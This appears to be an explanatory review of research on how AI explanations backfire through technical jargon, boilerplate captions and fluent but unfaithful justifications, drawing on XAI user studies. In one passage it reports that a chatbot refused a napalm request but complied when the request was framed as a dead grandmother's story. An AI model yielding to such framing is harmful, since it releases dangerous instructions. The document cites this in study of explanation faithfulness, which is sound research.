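# When AI explanations backfire: technical jargon, irrelevant boilerplate and misleading justifications

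## What AI explanations are for and how they go wrong

An AI explanation is any statement, from an AI system or its operator, of why the system produced an output, a decision or a refusal. Lenders, video services and chatbots supply these statements because users ask for reasons and some laws require them. The working assumption in explainable AI (XAI), the research field that designs and tests such explanations, is that people who know why a system did something will make better use of it. This is sometimes true, but an explanation can also backfire, which means that the user understands less, or judges the system's outputs less well, than with no explanation.

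Three invented cases show how. In the first, a bank's model turns down a loan, and the applicant receives this text: "Ensemble score 0.38, below calibrated cutoff. Top negative attributions: revolving utilisation, file thickness, inquiry velocity." Every item may be accurate, but the applicant needed to know that paying down a credit card would probably help, and will not recognise that in the term "revolving utilisation". This is jargon, which means specialist vocabulary or technical detail that the intended reader does not know.

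Suppose a video service recommends a film about boat engines with the caption "Recommended for you because of your activity". The same caption appears under every film on every viewer's page. It is boilerplate, stock text that the operator reuses regardless of the facts of the case. It is also an empty explanation, which has the form of a reason but adds no information. Researchers call such explanations "placebic", after the placebo.

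Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the average speed of a car that drives out at 60 km/h and returns along the same road at 40 km/h. The chatbot answers 50, and explains that the two legs are equally long, so each speed counts equally and the average lies halfway between. The right answer is 48, because the car spends more time on the slow leg. The user might have checked a bare "50", but the fluent explanation makes checking seem unnecessary.

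*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists the questions that lead people to seek an explanation, including how the system works, what it just did, why it did not do something else, and what to do if it gets things wrong. It also sets out the hypothesis behind the case for explaining AI, which is that a good explanation improves the user's understanding of the system, better understanding leads to well-placed trust, and well-placed trust leads to better decisions. The loan letter fails at the first step because it does not improve the user's understanding. The chatbot's justification fails at a later step because it raises users' confidence without making them better at spotting errors.

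Careless writing is only one reason explanations fail. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, relays two obstacles that Ed Felten identified: operators may keep an algorithm secret, and an algorithm may be too complex for a layperson to follow. Operators may then use boilerplate to protect the secret or jargon to describe the complexity.

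### The kinds of explanation people meet

The loan letter explains a decision by listing the facts that counted against the applicant. Other systems highlight inputs. In an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), a system rates the film review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative and marks "boring" as the word behind that verdict. A what-if explanation makes the same point by showing that replacing "boring" with "great" turns the verdict positive.

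Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, explain their answers in ordinary prose. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and justifies it. A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Users often don't see the trace itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold it and show what seems to be a summary.

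Chatbots also give reasons for refusing. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, how to make napalm. It refused, and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. When they put the same request in a story about a dead grandmother, the model complied, although both words were still there. Those two words alone therefore cannot have triggered the first refusal.

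### Understanding, trust and reliance

Understanding is the user's working picture of the system or of a particular output. Researchers measure it in two ways that people easily confuse. Satisfaction is a user's own rating of how good an explanation is. Hoffman and colleagues define it as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. Comprehension is what a user can correctly answer or do after the explanation, as measured by a test.

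Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, measured both in one experiment. They asked 189 US residents to choose the ages at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the state pension, to collect the most over a lifetime. After each of ten practice cases, all participants saw the best age. One group got no explanation, a second got an empty one, and a third got an informative one. For a person who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The informative one explained that a long life makes it worth filing later for higher monthly payments.

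Participants then worked through ten new cases without help. The informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the group without explanations by 2.87 and the empty-explanation group by 3.05. Only the gap between informative and empty explanations was statistically significant on this measure, though the informative group also earned larger accuracy bonuses than either other group. But the two groups that had read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. People who did well on the test were happier with the practice session, whichever text they had read, so a good rating may partly reflect a session that went well.

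A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), reports that people consistently lower their ratings of their own understanding after they have had to apply it. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which users who read rule-based explanations reported understanding the system better. However, they could predict its behaviour no better than people without explanations, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. These findings are a reason for caution with studies that collect only ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), texts that language models wrote about technical charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on a five-point scale. These ratings don't show whether readers could do more with the charts afterwards.

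Trust and reliance also need to be distinguished. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) treats trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour: acting on the system's advice. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe what people do to measure reliance.

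Trust doesn't always predict reliance, and understanding doesn't always predict either. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which revealing an algorithm's workings improved comprehension but did not change trust. They cite another in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on any of them. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI answers, complaining of invented facts and shallow reasoning, but relied on them heavily anyway, partly because asking a human expert is socially harder. In one of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), reliance was 83% on the first trial, before the assistant had a track record.

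### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether an explanation satisfies readers, and whether they understand it, are separate from whether it accurately describes the system. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg warned against confusing the two and suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the explanation has legal consequences.

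Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. It attributes its prediction to white blood cell count and serotonin level, which sound medically plausible, but the prediction actually depends on the number of days since the last visit and the weekday of the appointment. The explanation reassures the doctor, who accepts the prediction. In their opposite case, a student asks a model for the value of 5! and the model may have memorised the answer, 120. Explaining this faithfully would teach the student nothing. The student needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, even if the model never multiplied anything. So an unfaithful explanation does not always backfire, and much depends on whether the reader wants to learn the subject or check the model.

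Faithfulness also doesn't make an answer right. If the chatbot really did average 60 and 40, its justification faithfully described a mistake. Plausibility, meanwhile, depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical terms in a medical explanation may convince a layperson when a doctor would see the flaw, so jargon can persuade as well as confuse. They add that a faithful explanation can be too technical for anyone to act on.

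### Two directions of harm, and how to count them

Too much trust leads people to accept wrong AI outputs (overreliance), and too little leads them to reject correct ones (underreliance). Both errors are common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. They would have done better by taking the AI's advice more often, and an explanation that puts them off makes this underreliance worse.

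Palod and colleagues found a hint of the opposite harm. Participants rated post-hoc explanations as helpful more often than any other kind tested (83% of responses). Participants shown these explanations also accepted wrong answers most often, 58% of the time compared with 54% for those shown no explanation. With 25 people per group, the four-point gap is weak evidence by itself.

Two rates measure the directions separately. The right-acceptance rate is the share of correct AI answers that users accept, and the wrong-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect ones that they accept. An invented example shows why both are necessary. A system gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and a user decides which to accept.

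| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong answers caught (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Right-acceptance rate | 75% | 95% |
| Wrong-acceptance rate | 40% | 80% |
| Correct judgements (of 100) | 72 | 80 |

Overall accuracy rises from 72% to 80%, so the explanations would look successful in a study that measured only accuracy. But the share of errors that the user catches falls from 60% to 20%, and a user who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also reach 80% accuracy.

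The gain in accuracy depends on how often the system is right. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, *R* the right-acceptance rate and *W* the wrong-acceptance rate, then the user's accuracy is *pR* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *W*). Here the explanations add 0.20 to *R* and 0.40 to *W*, so they raise accuracy only if *p* is above two thirds. With a system that is right half the time, the same changes would cut accuracy from 67.5% to 57.5%. In the original example, the user accepts 16 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones, which is a net benefit only if accepting a wrong answer does less than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one.

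*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses signal detection theory to distinguish sensitivity, the ability to tell one kind of case from the other, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. In the invented example, the user becomes slightly worse at telling the cases apart (sensitivity falls from 0.93 to 0.80) and much readier to say yes (the criterion falls from −0.21 to −1.24).

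Benk and Miller found a similar pattern in 290 real people, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But compared with people who had no AI help, the criterion, or threshold for declaring a theme present, was 0.19 lower for those who received an AI recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also received an explanation. The parallel is close but inexact, because this is not quite the threshold for accepting an AI's answer.

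Many studies would miss such a shift. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen overreliance and only eight underreliance. Even the rates at which people accept correct and incorrect advice don't show whether the advice changed their decisions, since a person who accepts a right answer may have known it already. Most of these experiments therefore asked participants to decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

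### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can suggest a mechanism for an effect and show that the effect is possible, but it can't show how often it happens. Experiments on people can show that an explanation changed comprehension or acceptance rates, but they are often unrealistic. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 simulated the AI.

Tests on models check whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes these measures, which need no human participants, from measures of the mental picture that people form. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and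 their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Such tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful more reliably than they can confirm that it is faithful.

Training experiments change what a model learns from and observe how its explanations change. They can establish a cause in the model studied, but we can only infer whether a commercial developer's training has the same effect. Studies of chatbot output can show how common a stock phrase is, but researchers must also study readers to show that it does harm. Audits and legal rulings deal with live services and people who had something at stake. But a court decides whether an operator met a legal duty to explain, and an operator can do that with a letter the applicant does not understand.

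## Theory: why a poor explanation can satisfy a reader

In the Social Security experiment, people who read empty explanations were as satisfied as people who read informative ones. Philosophers and psychologists have several accounts of how this can happen. The accounts mostly agree about fluent explanations of wrong answers but make conflicting predictions about jargon.

### The feeling of understanding

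People judge an explanation partly by whether it feels right. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling is largely a form of overconfidence, with hindsight also contributing. People can have it about a false explanation and lack it about a true one. The Greek physician Galen presumably had it when he attributed a patient's melancholy to black bile. Darwin also found natural selection a satisfying explanation, and he was right. Trout objects that the feeling is a poor sign of truth, yet people tend to stop looking once they have it. De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, replied by defending a practical kind of understanding that does matter to knowledge, though one can accept this and still distrust the feeling.

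In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen suggests that people rely on the feeling of clarity, though it is unreliable, because they don't have time to investigate everything and need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough. They keep thinking while they are confused and stop once things seem clear. A manipulator can exploit this by making an explanation feel clear enough that readers stop before they reach its flaw, and has more freedom to make it feel clear than someone who also has to get it right.

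The chatbot's explanation of the average speed works the same way, though nobody designed it to deceive. A user who finds it clear will not ask how long each leg takes.

Nguyen offers the idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. A simpler, related idea has experimental support. People are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process, for instance because the font is legible, and to reject those that are difficult, so jargon should put readers off correct answers. Nguyen's account also predicts that false clarity will last longest where mistakes stay hidden. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges discover the error when a bridge collapses, but a loan applicant may never learn that the bank's stated reason was wrong.

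### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

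One suggested reason people overestimate their understanding of a device is that, if they can name its parts, they assume they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes another, that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that trying to explain something unrelated can also expose the overestimate.

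Zips don't come with explanations, so these experiments don't show whether reading an explanation creates the same illusion. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested this with 107 online participants, who saw an AI's estimates of the risk that borrowers would default. After seeing only the estimates, participants rated their understanding of the AI at 4.33 out of 7 on average. They then explored a table that coloured each fact about a borrower by how far it had raised or lowered the estimate, and their average rating rose to 4.75. But they correctly predicted the AI's output in only 2.66 of eight test questions on average, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After seeing their results, they rated their understanding at 3.64, lower than before the explanation.

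A supervised group of 40 people lowered their ratings as soon as they had to write down how the AI worked. The online participants, who had spent less time on the tasks, did not. The researchers didn't test comprehension before showing the coloured table, so participants may still have learned something from it. But the ratings were clearly too high, as we would expect from the illusion when any explanation, such as the loan letter, lets readers name a model's inputs without learning how the model combines them.

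### What readers assume about a writer

Boilerplate can satisfy readers without giving them a sudden insight. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that listeners interpret remarks by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. A cooperative speaker tells the truth and follows maxims of quantity (give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). Speakers can therefore convey more than they state. If a driver who has run out of petrol is told "There is a garage round the corner", the driver infers that the garage is probably open, because the remark would otherwise be useless.

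A viewer can make the same kind of inference about the caption "Recommended for you because of your activity". Assuming the caption is relevant, the viewer concludes that some particular activity prompted the recommendation, perhaps watching a documentary about canals last week. The viewer has made up this reason but credits the video service with providing it. The same habit may help explain an experiment in which people let a stranger use a photocopier first after the stranger gave a reason that carried no information.

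The maxim of manner leads readers to expect plain words unless there is a good reason for technical ones, so an applicant who reads "file thickness" may conclude that the subject needs such a term and that the bank has analysed it carefully. Experiments suggest that jargon can seem to fill gaps in an explanation. The maxim of quantity will also lead the applicant to assume that all three items in the letter matter. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that belief in an authority, which could be an AI, can also make a shallow explanation seem deep.

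On this account, jargon makes readers more accepting, but research on ease of processing implies that it makes them less accepting. Both effects could occur in different readers, since the letter may impress someone who trusts the bank but make someone who already suspects it feel fobbed off. Boilerplate should lose its effect once viewers notice the same caption under every film and stop assuming that someone chose it for them. Grice was writing about conversation between people, so applying his theory here assumes that readers expect the same cooperation from software.

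### The cost of checking

A reader can also ignore how an explanation feels and check the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

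In small and medium-sized mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided is hard, it reduced overreliance. Another group received the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. This list did no better than giving no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one. In a small exploratory test, 15 people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong suggestion.

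Like jargon, the written directions contain the necessary information in a form that few people will bother to use. They didn't make participants more trusting, so in this case a hard explanation was useless rather than persuasive. The result may not apply to loan applicants, because few of them know how thick a credit file should be, whereas everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall.

Fok and Weld propose in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only as far as they help people verify the answer. They compare the maze to computing problems that take very long to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. For the average speed, a verifiable explanation could assume a 120 km road. The car drives out in two hours and returns in three, so it covers 240 km in five hours, which is 48 km/h. Highlighting the influential words in a film review doesn't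 help people verify the answer. In one of their examples, the highlighted words praise the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because an explanation that misreports how the AI found an answer may still let people check that answer. They also point out that explanations can cause underreliance. If an AI gives a bad reason for a right answer, a user who notices may reject the answer too.

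Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published studies and judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld classified the studies.

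### What a convincing explanation proves

A reader who can't check an answer may still treat a convincing explanation as evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often wrong answers come with equally convincing explanations. Suppose that a system is right 60% of the time, and that it gives convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a convincingly explained answer is right is

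(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.32) ≈ 0.63.

The explanation should therefore raise a reader's confidence by only three percentage points. A reader who believes that just 30% of wrong answers come with convincing explanations will reach a confidence of 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 0.82, which is 19 points higher than is warranted.

The same mistaken belief makes the reader too suspicious of answers with unconvincing explanations:

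| | Convincing explanation | Unconvincing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance that the answer is right | 63% | 43% |
| This reader's estimate | 82% | 18% |

A reader who expects too much of explanations can judge an answer by how well its explanation is written, and so accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

The misplaced confidence also discourages checking. Let *L* be the loss from accepting a wrong answer, *c* the effort of checking, measured in the same units, and *q* the probability that the answer is right. If checking always reveals and corrects an error, it is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*L* is greater than *c*. Suppose *c* is 0.25*L*. At the true probability of 0.63, skipping the check loses 0.37*L* on average, so the reader should check. But a reader who believes the probability is 0.82 expects to lose only 0.18*L*, and so has reason to skip the check.

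Experience with people may explain why a reader would assume 30%, since someone who doesn't know an answer often struggles to justify it. Nguyen cites a Bayesian analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, which found that how easily a statement is processed is a good guide to its truth when a person encounters more true statements than false ones. But a language model can write just as fluently in support of a wrong answer, so relying on fluency may mislead a chatbot's readers.

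### Manipulation and accident

A poor explanation can satisfy a reader even when nobody has bad intentions. Nguyen gives the example of an excellent pastry shop, which is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat well even though the baker means no harm. Research on AI explanations also distinguishes deliberate manipulation from unintended harm. Designers call interfaces that steer people against their own interests "dark patterns", and in 2019 Michael Chromik and colleagues applied the term to explanations. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl later used "explainability pitfalls" for explanations that do harm even though nobody meant to manipulate the user.

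A lender might use jargon because a plain letter would invite disputes, or because it pasted the model's output into a template. Applicants would be equally confused in both cases. A ban on deceptive letters would address deliberate jargon, but a careless lender would discover the problem only by testing the letter on applicants.

Obscurity can also serve a purpose without anyone intending it to. Nguyen draws on the philosopher A. W. Eaton's idea that a feature can acquire a function if people keep reproducing it because of its effect. If a bank keeps using a letter because it draws few complaints, and it draws few complaints because applicants can't tell what to dispute, then obscurity has become part of the letter's function.

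### The case for deferring to an expert

People often have good reason to accept what they can't follow. Most patients can't check a doctor's reasoning, and Nguyen, who worries about manipulation, also holds that people with limited minds have to trust one another to make sense of the world. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, it is sensible to accept the AI's answer, even when it turns out to be wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person, not by whether a particular answer was right. By this standard, an explanation hasn't necessarily backfired if it leads users to accept wrong answers more often, because they may have relied on the system too little before.

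Explaining can also take more time than it is worth, even between honest people who want to understand each other. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models an explainer who searches for a concept that the listener shares and then builds on it. If the explainer has *N* concepts, all linked to each other, and the listener shares *K* of them, the search takes *N*/(*K* + 1) attempts on average. With 100 concepts, that is 50 attempts if they share one and 10 if they share nine. Each attempt takes time, so both sides may reasonably give up before they find a shared concept. The listener must then trust the explainer or go without the knowledge.

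This is a good argument for relying on a system with a strong record, but an explanation that nobody can follow adds nothing to that record. Truong and colleagues also consider trust an inferior substitute, because people who merely trust a conclusion can't adapt it or pass it on properly. They warn that language models may win trust with facile explanations and so reduce the demand for real ones. Deference also doesn't help the loan applicant, who won't learn to pay down a credit card just by trusting the bank's model, however accurate it is.

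### When theory predicts backfire

Persuasive explanations should increase overreliance most when a system justifies its errors about as well as its correct answers, readers expect the errors to be justified less well, and checking an answer takes as much work as solving the problem from scratch. The harm should persist if readers never find out that they were wrong. It should shrink, or turn into a benefit, when the explanation makes the error easy to see, as the path through the wall did. Boilerplate should be more misleading to people who see it once than to people who see it every day.

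The predicted effect of jargon depends on how readers interpret the difficulty. They will reject right answers if they take it as a warning and accept wrong ones if they take it as a sign of expertise. If they skip the hard parts, as the people with the written directions may have done, they will decide as well as they would with no explanation.

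## Experiments on jargon and excess detail

Theory doesn't settle whether readers take unfamiliar terms as a warning or as a sign of expertise. The largest set of experiments on this question tested explanations of science, not AI output. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine studies with 6,698 people to resolve an apparent contradiction. Psychologists had found that jargon makes explanations more satisfying, while researchers in science communication had found that it makes them harder to understand. The psychologists had mostly added jargon to poor explanations, whereas the communication researchers had mostly substituted jargon for plain words in good ones.

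### Jargon in good and bad explanations

One of the questions was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular explanation only restates the fact: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A complete explanation gives every step from cause to effect. Crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges energy, and some of that energy re-emerges as visible light. A minimal explanation gives only part of the mechanism.

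Cruz and Lombrozo wrote three versions of each explanation. The first was plain. The second added technical terms to the plain text, such as "charged leptons" (a family of particles that includes electrons). The third replaced plain words with technical terms without changing the length, as in "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Neither jargon version of the circular explanation shows what crushing has to do with leptons.

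Three groups of about 730 people rated the circular, minimal or complete explanations on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated rating of the plain version and how much jargon changed it. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| | Circular | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, plain version | 2.81 | 3.91 | 4.40 |
| Jargon added | +0.68 | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.08 (n.s.) |
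| Jargon substituted | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility, plain version | 4.25 | 4.82 | 5.23 |
| Jargon added | −0.10 (n.s.) | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Jargon substituted | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.68 points but did not make them any clearer. Adding it to complete explanations left satisfaction unchanged and lowered rated comprehensibility by 0.55. Circular explanations with added jargon still scored only about 3.5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.4 for complete explanations in plain words.

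The loan letter's opening, "Ensemble score 0.38, below calibrated cutoff", is close to circular. It means the model rejected the application because the model's score was too low. The applicant would probably notice this if the letter used plain words.

### How jargon seems to fill gaps

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers can tell when a circular explanation is missing something, but assume that the jargon supplies it. They asked another 1,014 people how much each explanation lacked information that a complete one would need. People saw missing information in the plain circular explanations, but saw less of it when jargon was added. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for a little over half of jargon's effect on satisfaction.

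To rule out the possibility that readers had learned something from the technical terms, the researchers made some up, turning "hydrolysis" into "dryholysis" in an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases. The invented terms still made circular explanations more satisfying. The same happened when the explanations appeared in mock social media posts and each participant saw only posts with jargon or only posts without it.

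The impression that an expert wrote the explanation can't fully account for jargon's effect. Jargon led participants to credit the writers with more expertise for both complete and circular explanations, but it made only the circular ones more satisfying. The impression of expertise may still contribute, since it grew more when the explanation was circular.

The statistical analysis shows only that ratings of gaps and ratings of satisfaction are correlated. A better test is to expose the gaps and see whether satisfaction falls, which could also protect readers. In one experiment, participants rated an explanation, tried to answer a follow-up question that only the complete version answered, and rated the explanation again. Among people who had read circular explanations, the question cut jargon's advantage in satisfaction from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In another experiment, participants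 had to explain the phenomenon themselves, and the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to just over 0.5. Both tasks reduced the effect of jargon, but about half of it remained.

Jargon also led people to overestimate what they had learned. Those who had read it had higher expectations of how well they would explain the phenomenon than those who had read plain text. But in a subset of 374 participants, 78% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained none of it, and new readers rated these no better than explanations by people who had read plain text. Among the people who left out the jargon, expectations before writing had no detectable correlation with how well their explanations did, and judgments after writing had a slight one (0.16).

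Participants judged texts without having to make a decision, so the experiments can't show whether jargon leads people to accept wrong answers. Cruz and Lombrozo also expect more sceptical readers to react differently, because the effect probably depends on believing that the terms are genuine and relevant. Being satisfied with jargon isn't necessarily foolish. In several of the experiments, jargon made people keener to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true, which is a good response for a loan applicant who can take the bank's letter to a debt adviser.

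### Technical and overlong explanations of AI

Studies of explanations from AI systems more often find that technical ones put people off. In an early example, *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl showed 78 users of the film site MovieLens 21 ways of presenting a recommendation and asked how likely they would be to see the film. A simple bar chart of ratings from people with similar tastes did best. Some explanations did worse than a recommendation with no explanation, including one that reported the average correlation between the user and those people. The study measured persuasion, though, and a user who was less keen to see the film may still have understood the recommendation.

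Researchers often blame such results on information overload, or giving people more information than they can process. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations, with more separate ideas and more repetition, slowed readers down and left them less satisfied.

*Explanations that backfire* (Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado, 2022) also suggests that too much information can overload people. Its 573 participants read about an AI that either decided which patients to treat first or predicted whether offenders would reoffend. The AI came with no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. Opaque explanations lowered trust and understanding. Simple explanations had stronger effects on both than detailed ones, despite containing less information. Only an abstract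 has been published, and it includes no effect sizes, quotations from the explanations or direct measure of overload. The opaque explanations may have failed because of their wording or because they left too much out.

Excess detail can do harm even when the wording is plain. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied software that explains its actions by listing its goals, beliefs and preferences. Suppose an office robot picks up its own staff card on the way to fetch coffee, and someone asks why. The full explanation has six items, including that Ann is not in her office and that the robot prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the robot took its own card instead of a colleague's. It needs only two items: the robot had a card, and it prefers using its own.

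Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone in three situations each. In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Median trust was also lower with full explanations, but not statistically significantly. People who read contrastive explanations, which were shorter, reported about half a point more trust on a five-point scale than people who read full ones, but not significantly more than people who read none.

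Winikoff speculates that the full explanations were too long or too complex. But people who read them were no more likely than readers of the short ones to find the level of detail wrong. Either they didn't notice the overload or something else lowered their confidence. For instance, a full explanation may mention an alternative the reader would have preferred.

More text does not always put people off. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that brief and extensive displays of an AI's reasoning raised agreement with it by about the same amount. Other experiments have found that longer answers can make users more confident.

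McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested the wording and content of explanations separately. The explanations described a trusted execution environment, secure hardware that keeps programs and data safe from the rest of the computer. They did not explain an AI's decision, though some of the scenarios involved AI. Across two surveys, 966 people imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device that used this hardware. The first survey compared 12 explanations. Some used the phrase "confidentiality and integrity", while others put this in plain words. Some also mentioned a threat that the hardware guards against, malicious software elsewhere on the computer.

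Plain wording helped people answer a question about who could access the data, but the improvement was statistically significant in only one of four scenarios. Naming the threat helped with a question about malicious software in three of the four scenarios, though that question asked for little more than what the explanation had just stated. On true-or-false questions, where guessing would give 50%, people answered 86.5% correctly about the hardware's capabilities but only 71.5% about its limits.

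The explanation hardly affected people's willingness to use the technology, and plain wording made them feel safer in only one scenario. McCall and colleagues point out that secure hardware can't address every privacy worry. People who doubt a company's intentions have little reason to change their minds when they learn how its chips work.

### When jargon raises trust and when it lowers it

These studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Cruz and Lombrozo mainly asked whether an explanation was satisfying, while most of the AI studies asked whether people trusted the system or would act on its output. A reader can find an explanation satisfying and still distrust the system that gave it. Cruz and Lombrozo's closest measure of trust was a rating of the source's expertise, which jargon raised for both good and bad explanations.

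Jargon is most likely to raise trust when the explanation would otherwise have an obvious gap, the reader assumes the terms are genuine, and the reader does not have to use them. It is most likely to lower trust when it replaces words the reader needed, or when the reader already suspects the operator. There is good evidence for the effect of a gap in the explanation, but the effect of suspicion is still mostly conjecture.

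If this is right, jargon hurts a lender that has a good reason for refusing a loan but may help one that doesn't. Readers' reactions would then be a poor check on lenders, which is an argument for legal rules such as the one that a formula does not count as an explanation.

### Does plain language help?

Plain language often makes explanations easier to understand. In *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), people who read simple summaries by a GPT model understood the science better than people who read complex ones from the journal *PNAS*. They also summarised it more accurately in their own words, according to the language models that graded them.

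The least knowledgeable readers benefit most. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compared machine-written summaries at three levels of complexity. Among readers least familiar with a topic, the simplest version scored 1.10 higher for understanding than the most complex. The gap was 0.63 for readers who knew slightly more, and there was no reliable difference for those who knew more than that. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, ratings of the texts about technical charts also improved most among people who had seen the fewest such charts.

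In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientifically trained readers preferred the simplified summaries overall, but replacing terms such as "NP-hard" with general phrases made the text less precise, which is a drawback for readers who know the subject.

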